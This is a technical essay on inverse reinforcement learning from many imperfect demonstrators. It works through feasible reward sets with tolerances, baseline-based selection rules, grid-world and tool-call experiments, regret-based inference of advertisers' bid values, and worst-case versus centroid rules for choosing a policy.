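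Like the lower bounds on a racing driver's loss, the limit on differences is useful only if the observer knows the scale of the reward. An observer who knows only that a demonstrator is fairly good cannot tell a reward that strongly favours a1 from a weaker one that favours a2.

Approximate recovery remains possible where some demonstrators are close to optimal. If one plays a1 99.9% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.001, the feasible values of Δ start at about −0.001, and a sequence of ever better demonstrators would bring that lower end arbitrarily close to zero. For the two drivers and their shortcuts, adding more drivers like them would not help. That case needs another kind of evidence, such as a policy known to be worse than both of theirs.

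## Hidden shortcuts and tool calls: two experiments without an expert

Tolerances alone cannot settle which reward to use, because the constant reward always satisfies them. To choose one reward, Kim and colleagues add a baseline policy, which the observer assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. If d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancies and d_base is the baseline's, their rule is to

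maximise r·(d̄ − d_base) over all rewards r in the feasible set

This rule selects the reward under which the average demonstrator beats the baseline by the largest margin. A constant reward gives a margin of zero, so the rule never selects one when another feasible reward gives a positive margin. The margin is linear in the reward, so a linear program can still find the selected reward. The rule derives from the 2024 linear program of Kim and colleagues, which compared a single expert with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

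### Three situations and three demonstrators

A small example shows what the tolerances and the baseline each contribute. There are three equally likely situations, each with a right and a wrong action, and the choice doesn't affect what happens next. The true reward gives 1/3 for each right action and 0 for each wrong one, and the reversed reward swaps these values. Each of three demonstrators chooses the right action in only one situation, and that situation differs between demonstrators.

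| Reward | Best return | Each demonstrator's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Reversed | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

In every situation, two of the three demonstrators choose the wrong action, so a maximum-likelihood fit to the pooled data favours the wrong action everywhere. With β = 1, the fit returns exactly the reversed reward. A tolerance of 2/9 is correct for all three demonstrators, but it doesn't exclude the reversed reward, under which they lose only 1/9.

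We can now add a baseline that always chooses the wrong action. The average demonstrator spends 1/9 of the time on each right action and the baseline spends none, so each right action has a weight of +1/9 in the rule. Each wrong action has a weight of 2/9 − 1/3, or −1/9. The lead is largest when all the reward is on right actions, but the baseline doesn't determine how to divide it among the three situations. A reward of 1 for the right action in the first situation alone would give the same lead as splitting that reward across all three.

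The tolerances determine how the reward is divided among the three situations. If the right action in situation k earns wₖ and the three amounts sum to one, the best return is 1/3 and the demonstrator who knows situation k earns wₖ/3, which leaves a gap of (1 − wₖ)/3. The tolerance limits this gap to 2/9, so each wₖ must be at least 1/3. Because the amounts sum to one, each must be exactly 1/3, and the rule selects the true reward.

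The exact match depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1/4, each wₖ can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and with a tolerance of 1/3 or more, the reward can give two situations no weight. A tolerance ε below 2/9 excludes the true reward and shrinks the difference between the two actions to 1.5ε, but the rule still ranks the right action first everywhere. With this baseline, understating everyone's tolerance equally does little harm.

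A poor choice of baseline does more damage. The next table keeps the tolerance at 2/9 and varies how often the baseline chooses the right action.

| Baseline chooses the right action | Weight of each right action | Selected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +1/9 | The true reward |
| 1/4 of the time | +1/36 | The true reward |
| 1/3 of the time | 0 | Any feasible reward |
| 1/2 of the time (uniform) | −1/18 | All on wrong actions |

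Kim and colleagues suggest using the uniform policy as the baseline when no natural one is available. Here that baseline reverses the inferred reward, because guessing is right half the time and the demonstrators are right only a third of the time. The reversed reward is therefore among those under which the demonstrators outperform the baseline by the most. This could not happen in the 2024 setting, because no policy beats an expert under the reward that the expert maximises.

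A baseline that is worse overall is not always enough either. Suppose the baseline is right half the time in the first situation and never in the other two. Under the true reward, it earns half as much as the demonstrators, but it beats their average in the first situation. The rule then selects a reward under which the two actions there tie, so the observer learns nothing about that situation.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from a language model's own responses, and rewards the model for responses that look like demonstrations. As the model improves, the classifier is refitted to its latest responses. In the three-situation example, a classifier that compares the demonstrators with an always-wrong learner would reward the right actions. Once the learner always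 chose correctly, only the demonstrators would choose wrong actions, so the refitted classifier would reward those. Without other restrictions, the process reaches equilibrium only when the learner is right a third of the time, like the demonstrators.

That is a good outcome if the demonstrators are much better than the learner, as in this study, where a small model learned from GPT-5.1's responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations produced answers that a judge preferred to the original model's in 79.0% of non-tied comparisons. Further training with the refitted reward raised this to 85.8%. But when every demonstrator is poor, a fixed baseline has an advantage, because the learner can keep moving away from it after overtaking the demonstrators.

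### Twenty portals

Kim and colleagues tested their rule on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. A walker starts in a random cell and tries to reach the goal in one corner. Four of the five actions move the walker one cell. The fifth takes the walker through a portal to a fixed exit elsewhere, or does nothing if the cell has no portal. Walkers who don't know about a portal take the route that would be best without it.

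In case 1, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows that portal and one more, and so on. The twentieth knows them all and is optimal. In case 2, each demonstrator knows just one portal, and no two know the same one, so adding demonstrators covers more portals but doesn't make any demonstrator more skilled. This is the city with twenty shortcuts again, except that a trip can take many steps.

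The researchers recorded 100 trips of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. They used a discount factor of 0.95, gave every demonstrator a tolerance of 0.1, and compared their rule with a maximum-entropy fit that set β = 1 for everyone. They measured how much the truly optimal policy loses under the selected reward, so a lower loss is better.

| Case and number of demonstrators | Feasible set with baseline | Maximum entropy |
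|---|---|---|
| Case 1, one demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Case 1, twenty demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Case 2, one demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Case 2, twenty demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

With a single demonstrator, the two cases are the same problem, since that person knows one portal in both. The differences of 0.039 and 0.030 between the corresponding rows must therefore come from the random maps and trips. Maximum entropy's improvement of 0.014 in case 2 is smaller than these differences, so it may be noise. The feasible-set method's improvement of 0.346 is far too large to be noise.

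Maximum entropy has trouble in case 2 because nineteen of the twenty demonstrators walk past each portal. In case 1, all twenty know the first portal, nineteen know the second, and so on down to the last, which only one knows. More than half know each of the first ten portals, but most walk past each of the last nine. This probably explains why the method improved in case 1 but remained far from the right answer, even with an optimal demonstrator in the data.

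The setting β = 1 may also have hurt it. At this setting, an action worth 1 more than each of the other four has only a 40% chance of being chosen. Rewards that sum to one over the whole grid rarely create larger differences than this, so the model predicts nearly random movement, while the demonstrators followed fixed routes. A higher β would have described them better, but most of them walk past most portals in case 2 regardless of β.

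### What a tolerance of 0.1 means in the grid

The grid has 400 cells and five actions, so the reward is spread over 2,000 state-action pairs, and its values must sum to one. On this scale, no policy can lose much more than 0.6. Losses are largest when the whole reward is for waiting in one cell near the centre. A walker who goes there and stays spends about 61% of the discounted time collecting it, or slightly more if a portal shortens the trip, while the optimal policy never waits there. Maximum entropy's losses of 0.55 to 0.59 are therefore close to the worst possible loss, and a tolerance of 0.1 is about a sixth of it.

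Whether 0.1 is correct for these demonstrators depends on where the true reward is, which Kim and colleagues do not specify. Suppose it is all on one action at the goal, which a walker can repeat forever. A walker who ignores every portal earns about 0.41, so a tolerance of 0.1 is correct for this walker if the best possible return is at most 0.51. But the recordings miss 13% of discounted time, which the walker would have spent at the goal. Even an optimal walker therefore appears to lose 0.13, and a tolerance of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. If the same reward is instead divided equally among the five actions at the goal, and the walker always uses just one of them, the returns and the loss are a fifth as large and the tolerance is easy to satisfy.

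A tolerance that is too strict in this way does not necessarily ruin the result, because a suitable mixture of the true reward and the constant one is still feasible. But the observer could no longer interpret 0.1 as a fact about the demonstrators. The experiment used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the optimal one in case 1, whose true gap is zero, so it provides little evidence about how useful it is to declare a different tolerance for each person.

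The results also concern the selected reward, while the recovery theorems concern the whole feasible set. When every tolerance is 0.1, the mixing argument in the previous section shows that the set always contains rewards under which the optimal policy loses at least 0.1. The losses of 0.002 and 0.043 are smaller than that, so they must be partly due to the baseline rule. Kim and colleagues say their coverage theorem predicts the improvement in case 2. The improvement is consistent with the general idea that coverage helps, but the theorem cannot guarantee a loss this small for the whole set.

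Another difficulty is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, and mixing some of it into any other reward lowers the loss. A loss of 0.043 could therefore mean that the optimal policy does nearly as well as possible under the selected reward, or that the reward barely distinguishes between policies.

In their 2024 experiments, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing behaviour. They computed the optimal occupancy under the learned reward and under the true one, and added up the absolute differences. Shrinking a reward doesn't affect this measure. On the grid, it would show whether a program that maximised the selected reward would use the portals.

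### From a linear program to a neural network

A linear program needs a separate unknown for each state and each state-action pair, which is impossible when the states are pieces of text. Kim and colleagues therefore also give an offline algorithm, one that learns from recordings without further access to the environment. One neural network gives the reward r(s, a), and another gives the value v(s) used in the linear program. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

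1. the average demonstrator's lead over the baseline, with a minus sign;
2. a penalty for each demonstrator whose loss exceeds the declared tolerance;
3. a penalty wherever v(s) is smaller than the reward of an action plus the discounted value of the next state.

Both penalties square the size of the violation. The third term covers only the state-action pairs in the recordings, so nothing checks whether an untried action would earn more than v allows. A tolerance also means something different here, because each reward can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the rewards no longer have to sum to 1.

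The two networks can be replaced by a single one that learns the advantage of each action:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)

If v is the best achievable value, the advantage is zero for an optimal action, and for any other action it is minus the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the two-road example, staying on the side street for one step has an advantage of −1/2. The hesitant driver spends a third of the time doing this and otherwise acts optimally, so the suboptimality gap is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, as before. In general,

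gap(r, d) = − Σ d(s, a) A(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The lead over the baseline can be written in the same way, because r·(d̄ − d_base) equals the sum of (d̄ − d_base) multiplied by A. The values of the states cancel, since both policies start from the same distribution. With K demonstrators, the loss function becomes

L(A) = − Σ (d̄ − d_base) A + λ₁ (1/K) Σₖ ρ(−Σ dₖ A − εₖ) + λ₂ E[ρ(A)]

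Here ρ(x) is zero for negative x and x² otherwise, λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties, and the last average runs over the recorded pairs. The last term penalizes positive advantages, which no action can have. This version needs no separate estimate of v and takes less compute to train, but it removes the upper limit on the size of the reward.

### Five tools and a placeholder

Kim and colleagues used the advantage version to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions. Each question requires one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. A correct answer lists one call per line and can refer to the previous line's result.

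Each of the five demonstrators knows one tool. When a line needs another tool, the demonstrator writes "unknown" instead of the tool's name but still fills in the right numbers. The baseline writes "unknown" on every line. All demonstrators again have a tolerance of 0.1, and both λ's are 1.

The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, then tested it on 200 new ones. For each new question, they gave it a correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name, and counted how often it scored the correct answer higher. Averaged over one to five demonstrators and ten runs, this win rate was 0.702 for their method and 0.323 for a maximum-entropy objective on the same model. Their method improved from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Training took nearly the same time with either objective.

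Kim and colleagues compare these figures with 0.5, which they give as the win rate of a constant reward. But their formula doesn't count ties as wins, so a constant reward would score 0. Random scores would achieve 0.5, so it is still a sensible benchmark. The average of 0.323 is clearly below it. The feasible-set method is clearly above it, but with every tool covered it still failed to prefer the correct answer about a quarter of the time.

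Maximum entropy's low score is harder to explain here than in the grid. Kim and colleagues attribute it to fitting pooled data from demonstrators who are all suboptimal. But the majority's answer in those data is "unknown", which does not appear in the test. When all five demonstrators are included, one in five writes the correct tool name on any given line and none writes the name of a different tool. A fit that reproduced these frequencies would rank the correct answer above the alternatives in the test. The maximum-entropy model must have learned the frequencies badly or generalised badly from them, so this failure is weak evidence that majorities mislead likelihood methods.

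The baseline, on the other hand, gives the feasible-set method a great deal of help. Treat each line as a separate choice, with all five tools equally common, and let x be the loss that the model assigns to writing "unknown". The correct call has an advantage of zero. The baseline always writes "unknown" and the demonstrators do so 80% of the time, so the loss function is

−0.2x + (0.8x − 0.1)²

provided that 0.8x exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. It is lowest at x = 0.28, where each demonstrator appears to lose 0.225. That is more than twice the declared tolerance, because training only penalises the excess and doesn't forbid it. With a tolerance of zero, x would still be 0.16, so the model would still prefer the correct call to "unknown". In this simplified version, then, the baseline determines which call is better and the tolerance only influences by how much.

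The baseline also made exactly the demonstrators' errors on every line, which is unusual, like the always-wrong policy in the three-situation example. A pretrained model that sometimes chose the right tool would be a more realistic baseline, but the rule could then discourage any tool that this model used correctly more often than the average demonstrator did.

### A fairer comparison

Maximum entropy received no baseline in either experiment, so part of the difference may come from the extra information a baseline provides. Likelihood methods can also use examples of bad behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, extends the maximum-entropy method to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. The learner must match the average feature counts of the successes. A second set of weights pushes it away from the failures, and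 each of these weights is proportional to the difference between the learner's count and that of the failures. In tests that included a robot navigating around people, this version learned faster and generalised better than ordinary maximum entropy, especially when successes were scarce.

It would not solve the three-situation example, though. If the observer counts the three demonstrators as successes and the always-wrong baseline as a failure, and gives each action in each situation its own feature, the learner still has to choose the right action a third of the time. That requirement fixes its behaviour, so the failures can't change it. Failures can help only where the successes don't determine what the learner does, for instance in situations the successful demonstrators never faced. Adding the baseline to the likelihood method in this form would therefore probably not have closed the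 gap in case 2.

Kim and colleagues don't report results for the baseline without tolerances, or for the tolerances with a different way of choosing a reward, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. The three-situation example suggests that the baseline may find the right actions by itself, while the tolerances stop the reward from concentrating on a few of them.

The fixed β is another limitation. IRLEED, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method for estimating each person's precision and bias, would have been a stronger baseline, at least in case 1, where skill varies. They tested it on a similar mixture with a simulated hopping robot, using one recording each from a good, a middling and a very poor policy, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. It learned better from the mixture than inverse soft-Q learning did, but not as well as from the good recording alone. They don't guarantee that its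 reward estimate is better than the standard method's. In case 2, everyone is equally skilled and nearly everyone ignores any given portal, so estimating individual skill would probably help much less.

Kim and colleagues also left out the ranking method. They say it did worse than both of the other methods in the grid and needs a strict order, which their setup does not assume. Case 2 may have no meaningful order, but in case 1 each demonstrator knows everything the previous one knows plus one more portal, so an observer who could declare tolerances could probably have ranked the demonstrators too.

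All the demonstrators in both experiments were programs that acted perfectly within their knowledge and made one prescribed mistake outside it. This isolates the effect of coverage well, and the result in case 2 is good evidence that the method can combine partial knowledge that a majority vote would lose. Neither experiment includes human errors such as forgetting a shortcut on some days or confidently using the wrong tool.

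With real people, the tolerances would usually be unknown as well. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring the penalties and the performance on validation data. But the penalties do not show when a tolerance has become too small, and measuring validation performance requires an existing way to recognise good behaviour. The researchers could measure it in the tool-call test because they had the correct answers.

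## Advertisers' bids: inferring values when the size of the error is unknown

An observer who doesn't know how large the demonstrators' errors are can treat their size as a second unknown. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) does this for advertisers who bid for space next to search results. The search engine has a record of every bid, but not of what a click is worth to the advertiser. To infer this value, the paper assumes only that advertisers learn well enough to do nearly as well as they would have with the best single bid. Economists had usually assumed that every bid was the best response to all the others, which is hard to believe in a market where competitors come and go and advertisers keep adjusting their bids.

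### Two unknowns for each advertiser

In these auctions, the search engine ranks advertisers by their bids, adjusted for the quality of the ad. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept the same position. If a click is worth v to an advertiser who averages P clicks and C in payments per auction, the average profit per auction is vP − C.

Regret is the profit the best fixed bid would have earned against the same competing bids, minus the advertiser's actual profit. It resembles the suboptimality gap, but compares the advertiser with the best fixed bid instead of the best possible policy. An advertiser who raises and lowers the bid at the right moments can therefore have negative regret.

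The search engine knows the other bids and the rules, so it can calculate what any alternative bid b′ would have done. Let ΔP(b′) be the extra clicks and ΔC(b′) the extra payment. The advertiser's regret is at most ε exactly when no alternative would have raised the profit by more than ε:

v ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′) ≤ ε for every alternative bid b′

Each alternative bid gives one linear inequality in the two unknowns, v and ε. Nekipelov and colleagues keep every pair (v, ε) that satisfies all of them. Bids that would have won more clicks set upper limits on v, and bids that would have won fewer set lower limits.

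This is close to the tolerance-based set of Kim and colleagues, except that nobody has to specify ε. It is left open because, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, an analyst may be willing to assume that regret is low without knowing how low. He also notes that a stricter measure, swap regret, gives a smaller set. Swap regret measures how much the advertiser could have gained by replacing each bid, wherever it occurred, with some other bid. Low swap regret implies low ordinary regret, so assuming it can only narrow the range of values.

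Recent theory also gives a reason not to assume that regret is small. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study advertisers with budgets or targets for return on investment. They prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient bidding method can guarantee low regret for all of them at once, even if the platform coordinates their bids. This is a worst-case result, and regret may be small in many markets. But in their simulations with only three bidders, widely used bidding algorithms cycled, and every bidder's total regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

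### An advertiser whom no value fits exactly

Suppose a higher bid would have won 0.2 more clicks per auction and cost 6 cents more, while a lower bid would have won 0.3 fewer clicks and saved 12 cents. In dollars, the two inequalities are

0.2v − 0.06 ≤ ε

0.12 − 0.3v ≤ ε

If the advertiser has zero regret, v must be at most 0.30, because the advertiser passed up extra clicks at 30 cents each. But v must also be at least 0.40, because the advertiser paid 40 cents each for clicks that it would have lost with a lower bid, so no value of v is consistent with both choices.

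| Regret allowed (ε) | Lowest value of a click | Highest value of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None fits | None fits |
| 0.012 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The regret is at least 0.012, whatever a click is worth. Using the higher bid 60% of the time and the lower bid 40% of the time would have won the same number of clicks for 1.2 cents less per auction. Since the mixture is better by 1.2 cents, at least one of the two bids must be better by at least that much on its own.

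The data therefore put a lower limit on the advertiser's error, but no upper limit. If a click is worth 60 cents, the regret is 6 cents. An analyst who allowed only 3 cents of regret would conclude that a click is worth between 30 and 45 cents, and the data would not contradict this.

### Bids on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They chose nine accounts in one industry whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, probably because software set them. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid. For each listing, the researchers calculated the effect of every possible bid in whole cents and found the range of values for each level of regret.

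To summarise so many sets, the researchers chose from each the value with the smallest relative regret, which is regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid. This smallest regret was practically zero or less for about 30% of an account's listings. For the rest, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, which they interpret as a sign that many listings were still in a learning phase. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value. Bidding below value can make sense in this kind of auction, because a lower position may save more money than the lost clicks are worth.

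Nobody knew the advertisers' real values, so the researchers couldn't check these estimates. The 60% figure also depends on choosing the point with the smallest regret. The method assumes that the value of a click stayed the same all week, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

The method can also fail to put an upper limit on an advertiser's value. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, used it on estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow. Most of the agents had small budgets that they spent completely. Once the budget is spent, a higher bid can't buy more advertising, so an agent can have low regret however high their value is.

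### What justifies the smallest regret

Choosing the value with the smallest regret is again a point estimate. Hartline calls it "a reasonable way to identify one point", and it assumes the advertiser made the smallest possible mistake. But Jalaly and colleagues point out that the regret found this way is only a lower bound on the actual regret.

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, give a statistical justification for choosing the value with the smallest regret. They assume that a sequence of bids becomes exponentially less likely, at a rate λ, as its regret grows, which makes that value the most probable one. This is maximum likelihood with a Boltzmann-like model, applied to a whole history of bids instead of single choices. The derivation also assumes that a normalising constant is the same for every value, which they admit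 isn't a realistic description of behaviour.

The estimate therefore has a familiar weakness, even though each bidder's value is inferred separately and cannot be skewed by a majority. A bidder who makes the same mistake throughout looks like a sensible bidder with a different value. An earlier laboratory experiment shows this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) analysed auctions in which 120 people, in groups of five, played advertisers. The experimenters assigned each person a value between 21 and 45 coins per click, so the true values were known.

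People with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Those with the lowest value lost more than 50%, because they kept overbidding for positions that weren't worth the price to them. In the auctions with Bing's type of pricing, the smallest-regret method estimated the lowest-value bidders' value at 137% of the true value on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. Methods that assumed an equilibrium also overestimated these bidders' value, and the smallest-regret method was at least as accurate as those methods overall.

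Jalaly and colleagues suggest that using relative regret partly causes such errors, because a given loss is smaller relative to a larger value. They use absolute regret instead. But the procedure Nisan and Noti describe already minimises absolute regret, so changing the measure would not remove the bias.

Averaging over the possible values works better. In the later paper, Nisan and Noti weight each value by exp(−λ × regret) and take the mean. In the worked example, regret rises by 0.3 for each dollar below 0.36, but only by 0.2 for each dollar above it. Higher values therefore get more weight, and with λ = 100 the estimate moves from 0.36 to about 0.38. For the low-value bidders in the laboratory, regret rose more slowly below the least-regret value, so averaging pulled their estimates down towards the truth. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in payoff units for the two-player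 games and in coins for the auctions.

| Experiment | Equilibrium methods | Smallest regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Auctions where honest bidding is optimal | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Auctions with Bing's type of pricing | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

This is good evidence for using all the low-regret values instead of only the best-fitting one. However, averaging helps only to the extent that the true value still has substantial weight, and the average depends on λ and the range of values considered. Nisan and Noti found that the improvement held for a wide range of λ.

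### Rewards with no fixed unit

Zero regret was impossible in the worked example because payments were in dollars, which fixed their weight at 1. If we didn't know how much the advertiser cared about money and gave payments an unknown weight w, the inequalities would become 0.2v − 0.06w ≤ ε and 0.12w − 0.3v ≤ ε. Dividing v and w by ten would then divide the smallest regret by ten, and if both were zero, any behaviour would have zero regret.

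Most inverse reinforcement learning problems are like this second version. The constant reward satisfies every tolerance, so tolerances that are too low never cause a contradiction.

In the two-action data, the careful demonstrator plays a1 90% of the time and the careless ones always play a2. Suppose a1 is truly better by 0.8, so each careless demonstrator loses 0.8. If we declare a tolerance of 0.1 for everyone, the feasible differences Δ run from −0.111 to 0.1. This narrow range excludes the true difference and wrongly suggests that the two actions are almost equally good. If we declare a tolerance of zero for everyone, only Δ = 0 remains, because demonstrators who choose different actions can all be optimal only if the actions are equally good.

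One could make contradictions possible by excluding constant rewards and rescaling each of the others so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The two-action problem would then have only two candidate rewards.

| Candidate | Careful demonstrator loses | Each careless demonstrator loses |
|---|---|---|
| a1 better by 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| a2 better by 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

A tolerance of 0.1 for everyone now rules out both, so the observer learns that at least one declaration is wrong, but not which one. Choosing the reward that needs the smallest correction would favour a2, because raising the careful demonstrator's tolerance to 0.9 is a smaller increase than raising a careless one's to 1. The smallest-regret rule thus leads to the same mistake as maximum likelihood here. In larger problems, this rescaling also makes the feasible set harder to search, as lower bounds on losses do.

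Information about differences in performance can expose some mistakes too. Kim and colleagues let an observer require that one demonstrator beat another by at least a stated margin. If the careful demonstrator must beat the careless ones by 0.2, then 0.9Δ ≥ 0.2 and Δ is at least 0.222. A tolerance of 0.1 for the careless demonstrators caps Δ at 0.1, so no reward is feasible. But with a more cautious margin of 0.05, Δ can lie between 0.056 and 0.1, and the observer again misses the mistake. Like a lower bound on someone's loss, a margin helps only if the observer knows the scale of the reward.

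Payments can supply that scale if the observer can intervene. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who pays agents for particular actions while the agents learn. For a single agent, the principal keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as small as possible, until the average payments cancel the agent's preferences. If the agent values a1 at 0.8 more than a2, the average payment for a2 ends up 0.8 higher than the one for a1. The researchers prove that this recovers the differences in value to any desired accuracy for any agent whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An agent who played a2 whatever the payments would violate that assumption. The method also can't be used on recordings of past behaviour, because the observer can't change the payments.

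### Lowering the tolerances gradually

When the tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues advise lowering them gradually while monitoring the penalties and validation performance. The version for neural networks has these penalties, but the exact linear program does not.

The two-action data show how these penalties behave. Take one careful and two careless demonstrators, a baseline that always plays a2, and a penalty strength of 1. The careful demonstrator's tolerance stays at 0.1. If we calculate the best achievable return exactly, training minimises

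−0.3Δ + (1/3) × 2 × max(0, Δ − t)²

for positive Δ, where t is the tolerance of each careless demonstrator. The first term is the lead over the baseline, with a minus sign, and the second is the penalty. The careful demonstrator never exceeds the tolerance and adds nothing.

| Tolerance of careless demonstrators (t) | Learned Δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.027 |
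| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.034 |

The penalty starts to rise once the tolerance t falls below 1, although any tolerance down to 0.8 is still correct if the true difference is 0.8. It stops rising at about t = 0.78, just after the tolerance has become too small, and is the same at 0.5 as at 0. More importantly, the table would be identical if the true difference were 0.3, because the demonstrators would behave the same way, so no rule based on the penalties could determine whether to stop lowering t at 0.8 or at 0.3.

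Validation performance doesn't help choose the tolerance here either, because the learned reward ranks a1 first at every tolerance, so a program that maximises it always plays the right action. That is enough for someone who only wants the right action, but not for someone deciding whether a1 is worth an extra cost. In problems with several goals to balance, too strict a tolerance could distort the balance enough to make the program perform visibly worse, and validation would then be useful.

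Kim and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tolerances in a principled way is still an open problem. Until someone solves it, an observer can follow the auction study and report what each tolerance implies. In the two-action data, a tolerance of t for the careless demonstrators means that a1 is better by at most t. A reader who thinks these demonstrators could be losing 0.8 can then see that a result based on t = 0.1 doesn't apply.

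## Choosing a reward or a policy when many rewards remain possible

A feasible set of rewards may not determine which action is best. In the two-action data, a tolerance of 0.1 for the careful demonstrator leaves Δ, the reward of a1 minus that of a2, anywhere between −0.111 and 1, so a1 is better under most of these rewards but a2 is better under some. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three ways to choose a policy in this situation. Best-case methods take any reward from the set and maximise it, worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss, and on-average methods minimise the average loss.

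### Three rules applied to one interval

A policy's regret is its suboptimality gap under the true reward. A policy that plays a1 with probability p has regret (1 − p)Δ if Δ is positive and −pΔ if Δ is negative.

Lazzati and Metelli count the maximum-entropy method among the best-case methods, which work well if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. In the example, a linear program with no further instructions could return either end of the interval, so its user might always play a1 or always play a2. The baseline rule would choose Δ = 1 if the baseline plays a1 less often than the average demonstrator.

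The worst-case rule chooses p, the probability of playing a1, to minimize the larger of the regrets at the two ends of the range of Δ. The regret is 1 − p at Δ = 1 and 0.111p at Δ = −0.111, so the larger is minimized when the two are equal, at p = 0.9. The resulting policy plays a1 90% of the time, exactly as the careful demonstrator does, and has a regret of at most 0.1.

If every value of Δ in the interval is equally likely, the average is 0.444. This is positive, so the on-average rule always plays a1.

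| Policy | Which rule chooses it | Worst regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a2 | An arbitrary pick with Δ below 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Always a1 | An arbitrary pick with Δ above 0, or the average | 0.111 | 0.006 |
| a1 90% of the time | The worst case | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The worst-case rule lowers the worst regret by only 0.011 and makes the average regret nine times as large. It resembles the demonstrator because copying any demonstrator loses at most that demonstrator's tolerance under every feasible reward, so the rule's worst regret is at most the smallest tolerance. But the rule doesn't always copy. With a tolerance of 0.3, the interval runs from −0.333 to 1, and the rule plays a1 75% of the time, less often than the demonstrator does.

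Picking a feasible reward arbitrarily is reasonable only if all the feasible rewards lead to much the same behaviour. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. Averaging requires a weight for every reward, although in this example any weights that make the average of Δ positive lead to the same action.

Every rule also requires the true reward to be in the set. In the earlier case, a1 is better by 0.8, but a tolerance of 0.1 for everyone limits Δ to between −0.111 and 0.1. The average Δ is then slightly negative, so the on-average rule always plays a2 and loses 0.8. The worst-case rule plays a1 47% of the time. Its calculated regret is at most 0.053, but its actual regret is 0.42.

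### Averaging over rewards

Lazzati and Metelli call the average reward the centroid. Once someone has calculated it, choosing a policy is easy, because the policy that maximises the centroid also has the smallest average regret. This follows because a policy's return is linear in the reward and the best achievable return doesn't depend on the policy chosen. The result also holds when the policy has to work in a new environment or stay within a budget, the two uses they have in mind.

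The weights are hard to choose. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the feasible set is unbounded and no uniform distribution over it exists. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior solves this by giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this seemingly neutral prior favours some policies over others.

Their counterexample has two states with two actions in each. A driver on a side street can stay there or turn permanently onto a main road, which has a left and a right lane. The discount factor is close to 1, so the one-off reward for turning hardly matters. Staying is then optimal only if the side street's reward is higher than both lanes' rewards. The three rewards are independent and random, so this happens a third of the time. Two policies stay, differing only in which lane they would choose on the main road, and each is optimal for a sixth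 of reward functions. Each of the two policies that turn is optimal for a third. The prior therefore favours turning, because either lane could have the highest reward.

To correct this, Lazzati and Metelli limit values and losses instead of rewards. As in the racing problem, the expert's long-run value V in each state and the loss from each action the expert avoids together determine the reward. The new prior draws each V uniformly from a range centred on zero and each loss uniformly between zero and a maximum. They make the range for V depend on the policy so that every deterministic policy has the same total weight.

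This prior makes the centroid easy to calculate. The values average to zero, and each loss averages to half its maximum. After rescaling, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in every state the expert visited and 0 to every other action in those states. In states the expert never visited, all actions get the same reward. An observer can compute the centroid using only recordings of the expert. If the expert visits 50 states and each appears in at least a tenth of the recordings, about 70 recordings are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

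Giving every policy equal weight is debatable. If the map listed two identical ways of staying on the side street, the prior probability of staying would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although the roads had not changed. Once the observer knows what the expert does, every feasible reward is consistent with that behavior, so the weights of different policies affect the centroid only in states the expert never visited. In the states the expert did visit, the centroid depends on how the prior spreads values and losses within the feasible set.

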